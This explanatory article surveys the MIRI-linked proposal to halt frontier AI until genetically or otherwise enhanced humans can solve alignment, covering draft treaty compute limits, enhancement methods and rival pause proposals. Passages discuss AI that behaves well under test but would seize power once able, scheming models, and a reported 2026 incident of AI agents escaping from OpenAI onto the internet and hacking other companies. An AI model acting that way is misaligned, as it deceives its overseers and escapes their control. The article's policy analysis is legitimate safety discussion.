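# Halting frontier AI until enhanced humans can solve alignment

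## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

Halting frontier AI until enhanced humans can solve alignment is an AI policy proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have put forward since 2023. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Under the plan, governments first agree to a worldwide halt on building more capable general-purpose AI. During the halt, scientists find ways to raise human intelligence well above its present range. The enhanced people then work out how to build a superintelligent AI that would not turn against humanity. No one builds a superintelligent AI until they have done so.

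Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, so the halt has to come first. They argue that even people much smarter than Einstein probably could not solve alignment in the middle of a race, and that a large number of them would need years or decades. They are less committed to enhancement than to the halt. They call enhancement the most promising of several things humanity might try after a shutdown, but find it "very uncertain" that it would work, and they offer to cooperate with anyone who wants the shutdown but dislikes the rest of the proposal.

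MIRI as an institution is also more committed to the halt than to enhancement. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* makes an international halt the main policy aim and mentions enhancement only in footnotes, as the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he believed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He gave up that belief, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

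### Alignment and the first attempt

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Going by Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, these included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) falls between the two and performs at about the human level across mental tasks.

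Alignment is the problem of building an AI whose goals its makers and humanity would endorse, and which keeps those goals as it grows more capable. The first difficulty is that nobody writes the goals in. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights until the system's output scores well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers cannot then set a particular goal by hand, or say with certainty why the system made a given choice. Developers judge the goals mostly from how the system behaves in tests.

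Yudkowsky and Soares add that the first attempt at superintelligence has to succeed. They use "Before" for the period when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its makers from changing its goals, and "After" for when it could do either. As Steven Adler writes in his review of the book, engineers can run experiments only Before, but what they learn must still hold After, because a failure After leaves nobody to learn from it.

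The book's online supplement, which a commenter copied into the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the gap between testing an AI that can't take over and relying on one that can. In its example, somebody wants to make a co-worker named Bob dictator of the country. They could first try him out as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out, so the trial would reveal little about what he would do with an army. An AI that sees no realistic chance of taking over is in the same position as the mock dictator. Yudkowsky's older term for this problem, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is the "first critical try". He suspects that simple, robust alignment methods exist, but expects people without decades of trial and error to use complicated, fragile ones.

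An alignment researcher in the same discussion rejects the idea of one decisive test. This researcher expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely deployed than the last, and thinks a tendency to scheme would cause increasingly serious failures well before any model could kill everyone. On this view, if things still went wrong, humanity would have missed many chances to prevent it. Others replied that weaker models have no reason to attempt a takeover, because they would be unlikely to succeed. Few people in the exchange deny that early failures teach something, but they disagree about how much those lessons would apply to a model capable of takeover.

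### Halt, slowdown and company pause

A halt is an enforced international stop to building more capable general AI, with no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, describe a halt led by the United States and China. The book's website has a closely related draft treaty.

Both set their limits in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. The number used in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the resulting model can be. *Article IV* of the website's draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Each government must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ in its jurisdiction, whether its own or a company's, to a new inspection agency. If the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, the run is approved. Runs below 10²² need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that training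 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the ceiling is a little below models that they counted as near the frontier in 2025. The drafters admit in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that such numbers are guesses.

A limit on training runs alone would leak. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After four years a run at the legal ceiling would match one 81 times larger today (3⁴ = 81). So their halt covers research too. *Article VIII* of the website's draft restricts these kinds of work:

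- improvements to the methods behind frontier models
- training methods that spread a run over many sites or over consumer machines
- AI paradigms other than machine learning
- better AI chips, and better ways of making them

The treaty would ban some of this research and could allow the rest under monitoring. PauseAI, a campaign group, likewise wants to ban the publication of some algorithms and to consider limits on hardware progress.

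In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a halt essentially means stopping all AI research and development, because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. Scher and colleagues sound milder and exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Both proposals would let people keep using existing models. Chips that run ChatGPT could keep running it with inspectors in the data centre. Nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

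That leniency has an exception. Scher and colleagues say governments would also have to control the use of a finished model if it could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could automate much of AI research. They were writing about the models of 2025. In September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, reported that during the year AI agents had escaped onto the internet from inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. It is at least doubtful that the newest models still qualify for the leniency.

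The end condition is what would have to be true before governments lifted the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, settled agreement that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Enhanced humans are not on their list. The MIRI update acknowledges that regulators may struggle to recognise when it is safe to resume, and mentions Soares's suggestion that researchers pursue brain emulation or cognitive enhancement in the meantime, because success there is much easier to recognise.

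Some governments might want the ability to halt frontier AI development even if they don't yet want to use it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's governance researchers call the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed for a halt an "Off Switch".

A slowdown, by contrast, lets development continue at a deliberately slower pace, or stops it for a few months or years. The best-known example is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal, under which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier development so that neither has to worry about the other racing ahead. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would then take "maybe a decade or so".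 Without such a deal, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Plan A might not feel slow to ordinary people. AI would spread widely through the economy, and the summary on 80,000 Hours, the interviewer's site, mentions GDP potentially doubling every year. A reader commenting under *AI 2040*, the text of the plan, complains that it does nothing to stop anyone from finding a fundamentally more efficient learning algorithm. If the reader is right, the lack of limits on this research is the biggest practical difference between the plan and MIRI's halt.

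A pause by a single company is narrower still. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one laboratory stops what it defines as frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research. The laboratory moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if rivals don't also pause. People in this debate use terms loosely. For example, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats "a global pause" and "Plan A" as the same thing when summarising the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

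### Five routes to enhancement

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation. A clinic reads the genomes of several embryos from the same parents, adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a score that predicts intelligence, and transfers the embryo with the highest score. Choosing among only a few siblings limits the gain, so some advocates would repeat the selection over many rounds.

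Embryo editing directly changes the variants in an embryo or in a cell that will become one. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen groups it with other ways of assembling a chosen genome and says this is the group of methods that will work. He sees the main obstacle as epigenetic, because nobody yet knows how to give such a cell the chemical state it needs to develop into a healthy child.

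With both selection and editing, the child must grow up before working as a researcher. The remaining routes start with adults.

Adult gene editing would put the same favourable variants into an adult's brain cells. Getting the editing tools into those cells is hard, the tools damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, a unit explained below.

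A brain-computer interface is a set of electrodes that read from and write to neurons. Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with hard thinking, because nobody knows what the computer should contribute. He sees more promise in connecting distant areas of one brain, or two people's brains, to each other. Today's implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, and he guesses that a major effect within one brain would take more than a million.

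Uploading, or whole-brain emulation, means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. It is the example in the MIRI footnote. The slower processes inside neurons are still largely unknown. Benson-Tilsen warns that a half-successful upload could itself be a dangerous advance in AI.

### How to read "IQ 200"

IQ locates a person within a population. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. If scores follow the bell curve, each step up is much rarer than the last:

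| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in a billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 205 | 7 | 1 in 780 billion |

Publishers calibrate an IQ test on a sample of people, typically a couple of thousand. In a sample of 2,000, about three people will score above 145 and most likely nobody will reach 160, which is roughly where the major tests stop reporting scores. The table's figures beyond that point come from extending the curve. We would expect fewer than one person now alive to have an IQ of 200, so nobody can gather a group of such people and find out what they can do. IQ points also rank people rather than measure an amount of thinking, so a person at 200 would not be twice as clever as one at 100.

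Claims about enhancement usually involve another extrapolation. Benson-Tilsen notes that existing genetic scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, a little over one third. Raising a genome's score by ten standard deviations would therefore raise predicted IQ by somewhat more than three standard deviations, or about 50 points. This estimate assumes that effects measured among ordinary people keep adding up in a genome unlike any that has existed, which no one has tested.

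Benson-Tilsen aims for many people seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, nominally an IQ of 205. Yudkowsky and Soares give no number and describe people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.

### The positions and the questions that divide them

Yudkowsky and Soares want both to halt frontier AI and to enhance humans. Others want to halt or slow AI development and expect ordinary researchers to use the time well. Kokotajlo is one of them, and he thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time. The conditions Scher and colleagues set for ending a halt are compatible with that view. Opponents of a halt lasting decades think the danger is too uncertain or the downsides are too great. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book finds that it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing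 humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Scher and colleagues themselves list lost benefits from AI, costs to industry and some risk of authoritarian abuse as downsides of a halt.

Much of the disagreement is about whether unenhanced researchers could solve alignment if they had enough time. In a post that a commenter copied under MIRI's update, Yudkowsky says he no longer believes that civilisation as it stands would solve it in 30 to 50 years of hard work. Another commenter there thought ten years might be enough. The answer affects how long the halt would have to last, and therefore whether governments could maintain it.

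The parties also have to decide whether to exempt biology-only AI, meaning AI trained on biological data to solve biological problems, without general language or planning ability. Yudkowsky and Soares think that carefully targeted biology-only AI might speed up enhancement, and Article IV would let the treaty's executive council authorise exceptions for medical technology by a two-thirds vote. It is also unclear whether one political coalition could support both the halt and human enhancement, since voters who want superintelligence banned may also want to ban engineering babies.

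## The case for halting AI until enhanced humans can solve alignment

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. Yudkowsky responded in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the next day he explained what he would do with a halt. He wrote that more than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of that spring, and that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long, so six months would not be enough. He wanted the moratorium to bind governments and militaries too, with a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. The only exception he might allow was for AI trained solely on biology.

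An interviewer then asked Yudkowsky what the extra time was for. He said that nobody would solve alignment within a few years and that he was hoping for human intelligence enhancement, which was why he had mentioned biology in the article. He called this one of several "Hail Mary passes", desperate attempts that were unlikely to succeed. Another was to put people in brain scanners with a small light that came on whenever they reasoned backwards from the conclusion they wanted. He also suggested having a billion good-natured chatbots post on Twitter, and slicing, scanning and simulating a brain. He doubted there would be time for genetic engineering to work, and he expected everyone to die.

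Later texts are less tentative. In an online comment, Yudkowsky said his message to humanity was "back off and augment", rather than back off and find a clever theory. The strongest wording is in a footnote to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, which reports that he and Soares think people at their present level of ability shouldn't be attempting technical alignment at all. By January 2025, a podcast series on governing AGI had devoted an episode to the idea, Daniel Faggella's interview with Yudkowsky, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. The book followed in September 2025, and its online supplement, still available in June 2026, has the fullest version of the argument.

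The TIME article reads as if thirty years of ordinary research might be enough to solve alignment, provided governments could protect it. Two and a half years later, Yudkowsky no longer thought so, and he saw the halt as a way to get enhanced researchers as well as more time.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the earlier texts runs like this:

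1. Humanity gets no second try at superintelligence.
2. Researchers at today's level of ability can't reliably tell a real solution to alignment from one that only looks real.
3. An AI able to solve the problem for them would already be dangerous.
4. Enhanced humans, unlike AIs, would start with human motives.
5. Enhanced researchers would still need years or decades, so they can't win a race.

It follows that the halt has to come before the enhancement, and the enhancement before the superintelligence.

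A failed attempt at alignment would leave nobody to learn from it, which rules out the usual way of doing research. Scientists can ordinarily be wrong for a long time. Some give up their pet theories when experiments refute them, and the field waits for the others to retire. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this tolerable in chemistry, because one alchemist's mistake doesn't kill everyone else. In a field where a mistake could kill everyone, researchers have to know they are right before they act.

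Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a present-day researcher's belief that they have solved alignment is poor evidence that they have, though they don't think the problem is unsolvable. They give the example of alchemists, who believed they had learned how to turn lead into gold and couldn't tell that belief from actually knowing how, which requires nuclear physics. MIRI's own history probably adds to their pessimism. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push the institute began in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. That is one small group's experience, and a later section considers whether other unenhanced researchers could do better.

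A made-up example shows why the ability to judge proposals matters so much. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 10 would work. They recognise 9 of those 10, but also wrongly accept one in ten of the other 990. They now accept 108 proposals, of which only 9, or about 8%, work. If the researchers were twice as inventive, so that 20 of the 1,000 would work, the figure would rise to about 16%. If instead they wrongly accepted only one bad proposal in a thousand, it would rise to about 90%.

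Yudkowsky and Soares think that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might be enough to solve alignment. The researchers would have to design a system whose goals were right to begin with, and know when a design was sound, but they wouldn't have to match the system's intelligence or overpower it. A common objection is that somebody with an IQ of 200 has no hope of controlling a machine far more intelligent than that, but the plan doesn't depend on such control.

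Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhancement would mostly improve researchers' self-knowledge. Enhanced researchers might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that supported their own side. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but their confidence would match their success rate even in an unfamiliar field. Yudkowsky and Soares take Einstein as a partial precedent, because he worked out general relativity from a little evidence and a great deal of thought, long before anyone could measure the drift of clocks on satellites.

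Einstein is an imperfect example, because he also spent roughly the last thirty years of his life on a unified field theory that failed. Isaac Newton devoted decades to alchemy, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use to illustrate self-deception. They can correctly answer that neither man reached the level they have in mind, but nobody has ever observed the ability they are counting on. Judgement of this kind may well improve with intelligence, but whether it improves quickly enough for one or two steps to get from one in ten to one in a thousand is a guess.

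Many AI researchers accept that alignment looks too hard for them and propose to have AI solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this fails for two reasons. First, an AI that can solve a deep problem on which the best humans are stuck has to be very capable, and at that level it is dangerous whether or not it has solved anything. Second, developers can't train an AI to be brilliant at alignment and harmless otherwise, because training for a narrow skill requires answers that somebody can mark. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but nobody knows the right answers for aligning systems that don't exist yet, so nobody could mark the training examples or check the final proposal.

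One critic called "back off and augment" a worse version of OpenAI's plan, since both hand the alignment problem to something smarter. Another participant answered that the two plans leave different problems unsolved. An artificial alignment researcher is presumed to be intelligent but has to be made trustworthy, which nobody knows how to do. Making a human who is presumed to be trustworthy more intelligent is a problem in biology.

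That answer is only as good as the presumption. It also leaves ordinary officials no better able to verify a solution from enhanced researchers than one from an AI. They would have to trust the researchers' honesty and judgement, so the case for enhancement over AI assistance rests heavily on human motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", because an enhanced person would have much the same brain architecture and emotions as anyone else, and the most intelligent people alive already share the ordinary human wish to do right by others. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky argued that a chatbot doesn't necessarily acquire the same wishes by learning from human writing. He compared it to an actor, who can play a vampire slayer convincingly on television without being one. A model trained to predict everyone on the internet has to switch between all of them, he said, and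 whatever does the switching needn't resemble any of the people it imitates.

He and Soares see problems with enhanced humans. As with any team, it would be hard to ensure that the people building superintelligence acted in the interest of those they worked for, but far more would be at stake. He and Soares think it is reasonable to worry that the team might try to seize power. They expect these problems to be manageable if the team members start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent slowly, and work in a well-designed institution, which the two don't describe.

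One critic argued that anyone who fears machines smarter than people should also worry about humans with IQs above 300 who still have an ordinary appetite for status. Somebody else replied that today's AIs at best produce good outputs, while humans at least somewhat mean well and should continue to unless enhancement changes the brain radically. Yudkowsky gave a reason for caution in the 2023 interview, when his host imagined breeding people to be friendly. He said that selecting hard for one trait also brings along others that correlate with it, and that people nicer than anyone has ever been would be outside the range for which human psychology evolved, and strange things would happen to them. Selecting hard for intelligence presumably carries the same risk.

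Yudkowsky and Soares vouch for the motives of "modestly" smarter humans, but a modest gain in intelligence may not cure researchers' overconfidence. A larger gain might, but it would also make the researchers less like anyone whose motives we know. The argument therefore needs a range of intelligence in which researchers are no longer overconfident and their motives can still be trusted. No one has shown that such a range exists, though it is reasonable to hope that it does.

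Uploading fits the premise least well, yet it is the example the MIRI footnote gives. An uploaded person could run much faster than a living one. A commenter on the update worried that even the nicest human, raised to superintelligence and left running for millions of subjective years, could accidentally wipe out everyone else, say with a physics experiment. Another suggested uploading many different people and improving them slowly together, so that none got far ahead. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by proposing to enhance researchers only until they can design a superintelligence, so the researchers don't have to stay sane while becoming one.

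**Time.** The last premise is why the argument calls for a halt as well as research. Even if AI itself delivered the biotechnology and enhanced researchers arrived before superintelligence, they would arrive in the middle of the race. MIRI's internal forecast suggests they would have little time. In autumn 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll on when AGI would come, and MIRI reported a median of nine years. After nine years, a child born from an embryo edited that autumn would be eight years old.

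A commenter on MIRI's plans objected that if enhancement has to outpace AI, speeding up enhancement might do as much good as slowing AI, and that advocates of a shutdown should estimate both. An earlier remark by Gretta Duleba, then in charge of MIRI's communications, seems to invite this objection. She thought that some form of enhancement might start working with a little more time, rather than a lot, and let smarter people make faster progress on alignment. The supplement's timetable is more demanding. Researchers who needed ten years after enhancement would miss a nine-year deadline even if enhancement itself took no time.

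In the near term, the proposal depends mostly on the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares say that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032.

### How firmly its advocates hold it

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident about halting AI than about human enhancement, and they want humanity to invest in several paths that don't depend on AI. They claim no expertise in the biology. They say several biotechnology researchers have described promising approaches to them, and they offer to introduce scientists, funders and policymakers to one another. Their firmest claim about enhancement is that it gets far too little investment for what it might achieve.

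MIRI officially aims only for a halt, and its *2024 Communications Strategy* doesn't mention enhancement. Both that document and the strategy update say that humanity should eventually build superintelligence, and that never building it would be a tragedy. Enhancement is meant to let humanity do so safely. Yudkowsky therefore has less in common with people who want a permanent ban on superintelligence than the slogans suggest.

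People at MIRI also have different levels of hope about alignment research, as the footnote recording Yudkowsky and Soares's view notes. In the discussion below the update, someone writing as a MIRI member suggested that Soares might be less surprised than Yudkowsky by a breakthrough in alignment, and that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. Lisa Thiergart added a formal dissent to the update, in which she wanted MIRI to keep a substantial research effort, including experiments. She expected more from persuading laboratory leaders and building a scientific consensus than from regulation within one to three years. She didn't discuss enhancement, but her proposal makes sense only if unenhanced people can do useful technical work.

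MIRI kept funding alignment research by ordinary humans while two of its leading figures thought ordinary humans shouldn't attempt it. This isn't quite a contradiction, because the update describes a portfolio and some of the research was meant to support policy.

### A test that officials could apply

Soares also argues that officials could recognise successful enhancement more easily than they could judge an AI safe. This reason would still count if his others turned out weaker than he thinks. In its update, MIRI adds that enhancement carries much lower risks and could bring many of the benefits people want from AGI in the near term, including help against other threats to human survival.

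Enhancement would be easier to judge than the safety of a superintelligence. An official could give an enhanced mathematician problems whose solutions others can check, or compare her forecasts with events over several years. Safety tests of a superintelligence face the mock-dictator problem, in which good behaviour during a test doesn't show what the system would do once it could overpower humans.

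However, these tests would show only that the enhancement had worked. Once the enhanced researchers produced a design for superintelligence, the official would again face a proposal she couldn't evaluate, and someone would still have to decide whether to build it. But she would now have the researchers' record on questions whose answers she could eventually check. Laypeople trust surgeons and bridge engineers on the same basis. The record is weaker evidence here, because none of the earlier questions would have been about a superintelligence, but it is better than no record.

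### Benson-Tilsen: intelligence helps even before alignment

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked at MIRI for seven years and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote the germline route, meaning the selection or editing of embryos. On the podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he argued for stopping AGI development and making it as disreputable as gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new and possibly dangerous abilities. A month later he addressed a question people had been asking about his work, which was whether enhancement makes extinction more likely, since some of the extra geniuses will presumably build AGI.

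*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) gives Benson-Tilsen's reasons for thinking that human intelligence amplification (HIA) makes extinction less likely. One is deference to Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on the subject. His quickest argument is the reversal test, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped devise as a check on status quo bias. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible one by luck, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce the risk.

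Benson-Tilsen adds that this argument isn't really a proof, and its first step is the weak point. He answers "no" to the question about making people less intelligent. But a less intelligent humanity would presumably take longer to build AGI, and everyone who wants a halt values delay. Such a humanity would also be worse at alignment and diplomacy, so the overall effect is unclear, and the reversal test can't settle it.

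His better argument is that doing good is harder than causing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but healing one takes detailed knowledge of where to cut and what to do afterwards. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down is easier than getting usable power from it. Likewise, he argues, a beneficial AI is harder to make than a destructive one, because few of the possible outcomes are good and reaching one takes more understanding, and so more brainpower.

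People who merely want to build AGI, safe or not, can learn from failed attempts because they survive them. People who want a safe AGI can't learn that way from the attempt that matters, because they wouldn't survive its failure. Trial and error therefore favours the reckless project, while the careful project depends on foresight, which enhancement would improve. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but AGI developers don't rely on trial and error alone. They also benefit when clever people find ways to make training more efficient. For Benson-Tilsen's conclusion to hold, extra intelligence must help the careful more than it helps the reckless, which is plausible, though he has no measurement of either effect.

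His other arguments concern society at large, and here he departs furthest from Yudkowsky. In the supplement, enhanced people matter because they solve alignment. For Benson-Tilsen they would also make it easier to keep the halt in place:

- Millions of geniuses curing cancer and ageing would remove the main argument that companies offer for building AGI.
- A richer society would have more people and money to spare for monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties.
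- If enhancement were widely available, the majority who don't want AGI would gain in ability along with the minority who do.
- More intelligent AI researchers would find it easier to see that what they were building would kill them too.

He also expects attitudes to change. Researchers building AGI today can dismiss outside critics by saying they don't understand the technology. That would be harder if there were many people who were obviously smarter than the researchers and knew more about AI, and nearly all of them said to stop.

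Recent history is discouraging on this last point. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and other public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers whose warnings carried most weight that year, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were among the most eminent in the field. The laboratories carried on, including those whose heads had signed. Benson-Tilsen allows that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but argues that this gets harder as a danger becomes more vivid. Yet the heads of these laboratories acknowledged the danger and kept building, and greater intelligence wouldn't obviously have changed their reasons.

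Benson-Tilsen wrote in response to the objection that some enhanced people will work on AGI, which he calls valid. He replies that a society which steers its best minds into a lethal project already has a grave problem, and that fixing it will take brainpower. He finds some of the critics insincere, because if they believed that society reliably turned cleverness to bad ends, they would be working on that problem. The accusation is unfair, since people can notice a danger without devoting their careers to it. His reply also conveniently assumes that enhanced people will reform institutions before those institutions recruit them. That might happen under an enforced halt. Without one, enhanced people would enter the same job market as everyone else, and AGI projects could recruit them.

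### Wei Dai: the trouble isn't only alignment

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, also favours pausing AI and enhancing human intelligence, but for a broader reason than Yudkowsky's. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, and more recently he has concluded that they are just as bad at strategy, especially at choosing what to aim for. If so, an AI that faithfully did what its owners wanted would give enormous power to people who choose their aims badly. A pause would give people time to work on both alignment and this danger, and better human intelligence, rationality and philosophy would help with both.

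If unenhanced people solved alignment tomorrow, Yudkowsky's main reason for enhancement would disappear, because he wants enhanced people for that one job. But Dai's reason would remain, because humanity would still be about to acquire vast new powers without the wisdom to use them.

Dai doesn't rely on enhancement alone, though. When a correspondent asked what he would want if there were no pause, he said good strategic advice from AI, which might matter even more than AI that was competent at philosophy. AI might also speed up strategic and philosophical thinking more than it speeds up science, because scientists have to wait for experiments. He acknowledged that decision-makers might not think to ask the right questions, or might not trust the answers, and that AIs might tell different people different things. Yudkowsky and Soares would add their usual objection that nobody can check the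 advice.

Dai also doesn't take the safety of enhancement for granted. He asked whether Benson-Tilsen had written down the risks of attempting it. Benson-Tilsen pointed him to a long list of possible dangers of germline engineering and to an earlier discussion of value drift, the possibility that people's values change as their minds do. Benson-Tilsen admitted he hadn't treated value drift in much depth, which is a large gap because the plan relies on enhanced people keeping human motives.

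### GeneSmith: start the biology now

The pseudonymous writer GeneSmith, whose company works on making many gene edits at once, also hopes that enhanced humans can solve alignment. But while Yudkowsky and Soares say the halt has to come first, GeneSmith thinks the biological work has to be under way before any halt begins, or governments will gain time but have no way to use it.

The case depends on how much enhancement is already possible. GeneSmith estimates that about 20,000 genetic variants contribute to differences in intelligence, and that existing data would be enough to edit an embryo so that the resulting person had an IQ in the high 100s or low 200s. The same calculation gives a theoretical maximum of around 1,700, though GeneSmith concedes that this figure means little. Long before that, a developing child would run into limits such as the width of the birth canal and the brain's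 demand for energy. Like Benson-Tilsen, GeneSmith thinks the main obstacle to the smaller gain is turning an edited cell into an embryo. GeneSmith says that one promising method has stalled for lack of about $4 million for primate tests, while the United States spends tens of billions on AI infrastructure.

GeneSmith thought in early 2025 that, with enough funding, the technology might be five to eight years away, and that the children would then need a couple of decades to grow up. These figures warrant some skepticism because they rest on the same untested extrapolation as Benson-Tilsen's, and GeneSmith has a company in the field. GeneSmith prefers this route to uploading partly because biology limits its speed. For example, genetically enhanced people can't quickly make a million copies of themselves.

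GeneSmith doesn't accept all of Yudkowsky's argument and still thinks that if anybody solves alignment, it will most likely be intelligent people working on it now, so GeneSmith sees preparing the biology as a hedge. A commenter on MIRI's update made the same case for working on uploading now if a pause is likely to be short or fragile. Researchers who had already spent years building the field could use the whole pause, while newcomers would spend most of it getting started. If the halt has no end date, researchers can start from nothing once it begins.

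## The case for restraint without human enhancement

Many people who want to restrain AI see plenty to do with the extra time without human enhancement. They generally accept that humanity gets no second try at superintelligence, but they don't rely on the claim that researchers at today's level of ability can't tell a real solution to alignment from a false one.

### A long pause to build up the field

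Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, argued for a long pause in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, a 2023 reply to the policy researcher David Manheim. In his view, nobody has much idea how to make a smarter-than-human AI reliable, and people must learn how before one exists, because there will be little time afterward before the technology spreads and leads to human extinction. He wanted far more time to begin building an alignment field and to develop AI less opaque than today's. In the comments he called a global pause of several decades, enforced by governments, a workable path to survival.

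The wish for less opaque AI is probably the most important part. If the townspeople could have read Bob's intentions, they would hardly have needed to test him as mock dictator. If a generation of ordinary researchers replaced today's networks with systems they could read, they would have an easier alignment problem as well as more time. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that somebody still has to judge whether the researchers have read a system correctly, and that extra decades would produce more proposals but not better judges.

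Bensinger thought it mattered little which company was ahead. He argued that a responsible company might avoid destroying the world with its own AGI but couldn't safely use that AGI to stop others from doing so. It would therefore do as much good by shutting down. He welcomed voluntary pauses even by the most careful companies, because a few extra months might give governments enough time to step in.

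Manheim thought a short pause could backfire. Companies would go on building data centres, collecting data and improving their methods, then use all of it to train much larger models. The alarming evidence that might have moved governments to act wouldn't appear during the pause. As an illustration, he made up odds of 50% for controlling AI given three years, against 10% given a two-year pause and then an eighteen-month scramble. Bensinger answered that nobody would solve alignment in three years on either schedule, so a pause put little at risk. His argument holds if the chance of success in three years is close to zero, but not if it is anywhere near 50%. Both preferred an indefinite moratorium to a temporary one.

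Bensinger also accepted that alignment research couldn't be exempt from restrictions permanently, because he expected successful work to produce some insights that make AI more capable. A halt that trained thousands of alignment researchers would also teach them a great deal about building AI, and somebody would have to vet their work.

Bensinger's post doesn't mention enhancement, although he described his view of the risk as similar to Yudkowsky's, and Soares reviewed the text. The omission doesn't necessarily mean he disagrees with them about enhancement. His argument supports a long pause whether or not humans are enhanced during it.

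Otto Barten, who runs a nonprofit that informs the public about extinction risks, and Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, wrote a version for general readers in the same year. They wanted governments to prohibit training any model likely to exceed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Regulators would judge a model's likely capability by the computation used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The United States and Britain could start at once because the leading laboratories were there, and a treaty that included China would follow. Companies have since passed GPT-4, so the proposal would now need a higher limit or a recall of existing models.

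Barten and Meindertsma set two conditions for lifting restrictions on AI training, with a stricter one for superintelligence. Regulators could let a company train a particular model once they were convinced that it wouldn't lead to a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Nobody could build superintelligence until researchers had "decisively solved" alignment and somebody had dealt with other problems, such as whose values the AI should have. Barten and Meindertsma point out that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, may want something completely different from a superintelligence than a textile worker in Bangladesh does. Enhanced researchers might solve the technical problem, but a higher IQ would give them no more right than anyone else to decide whose values the AI should have.

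### Plan A

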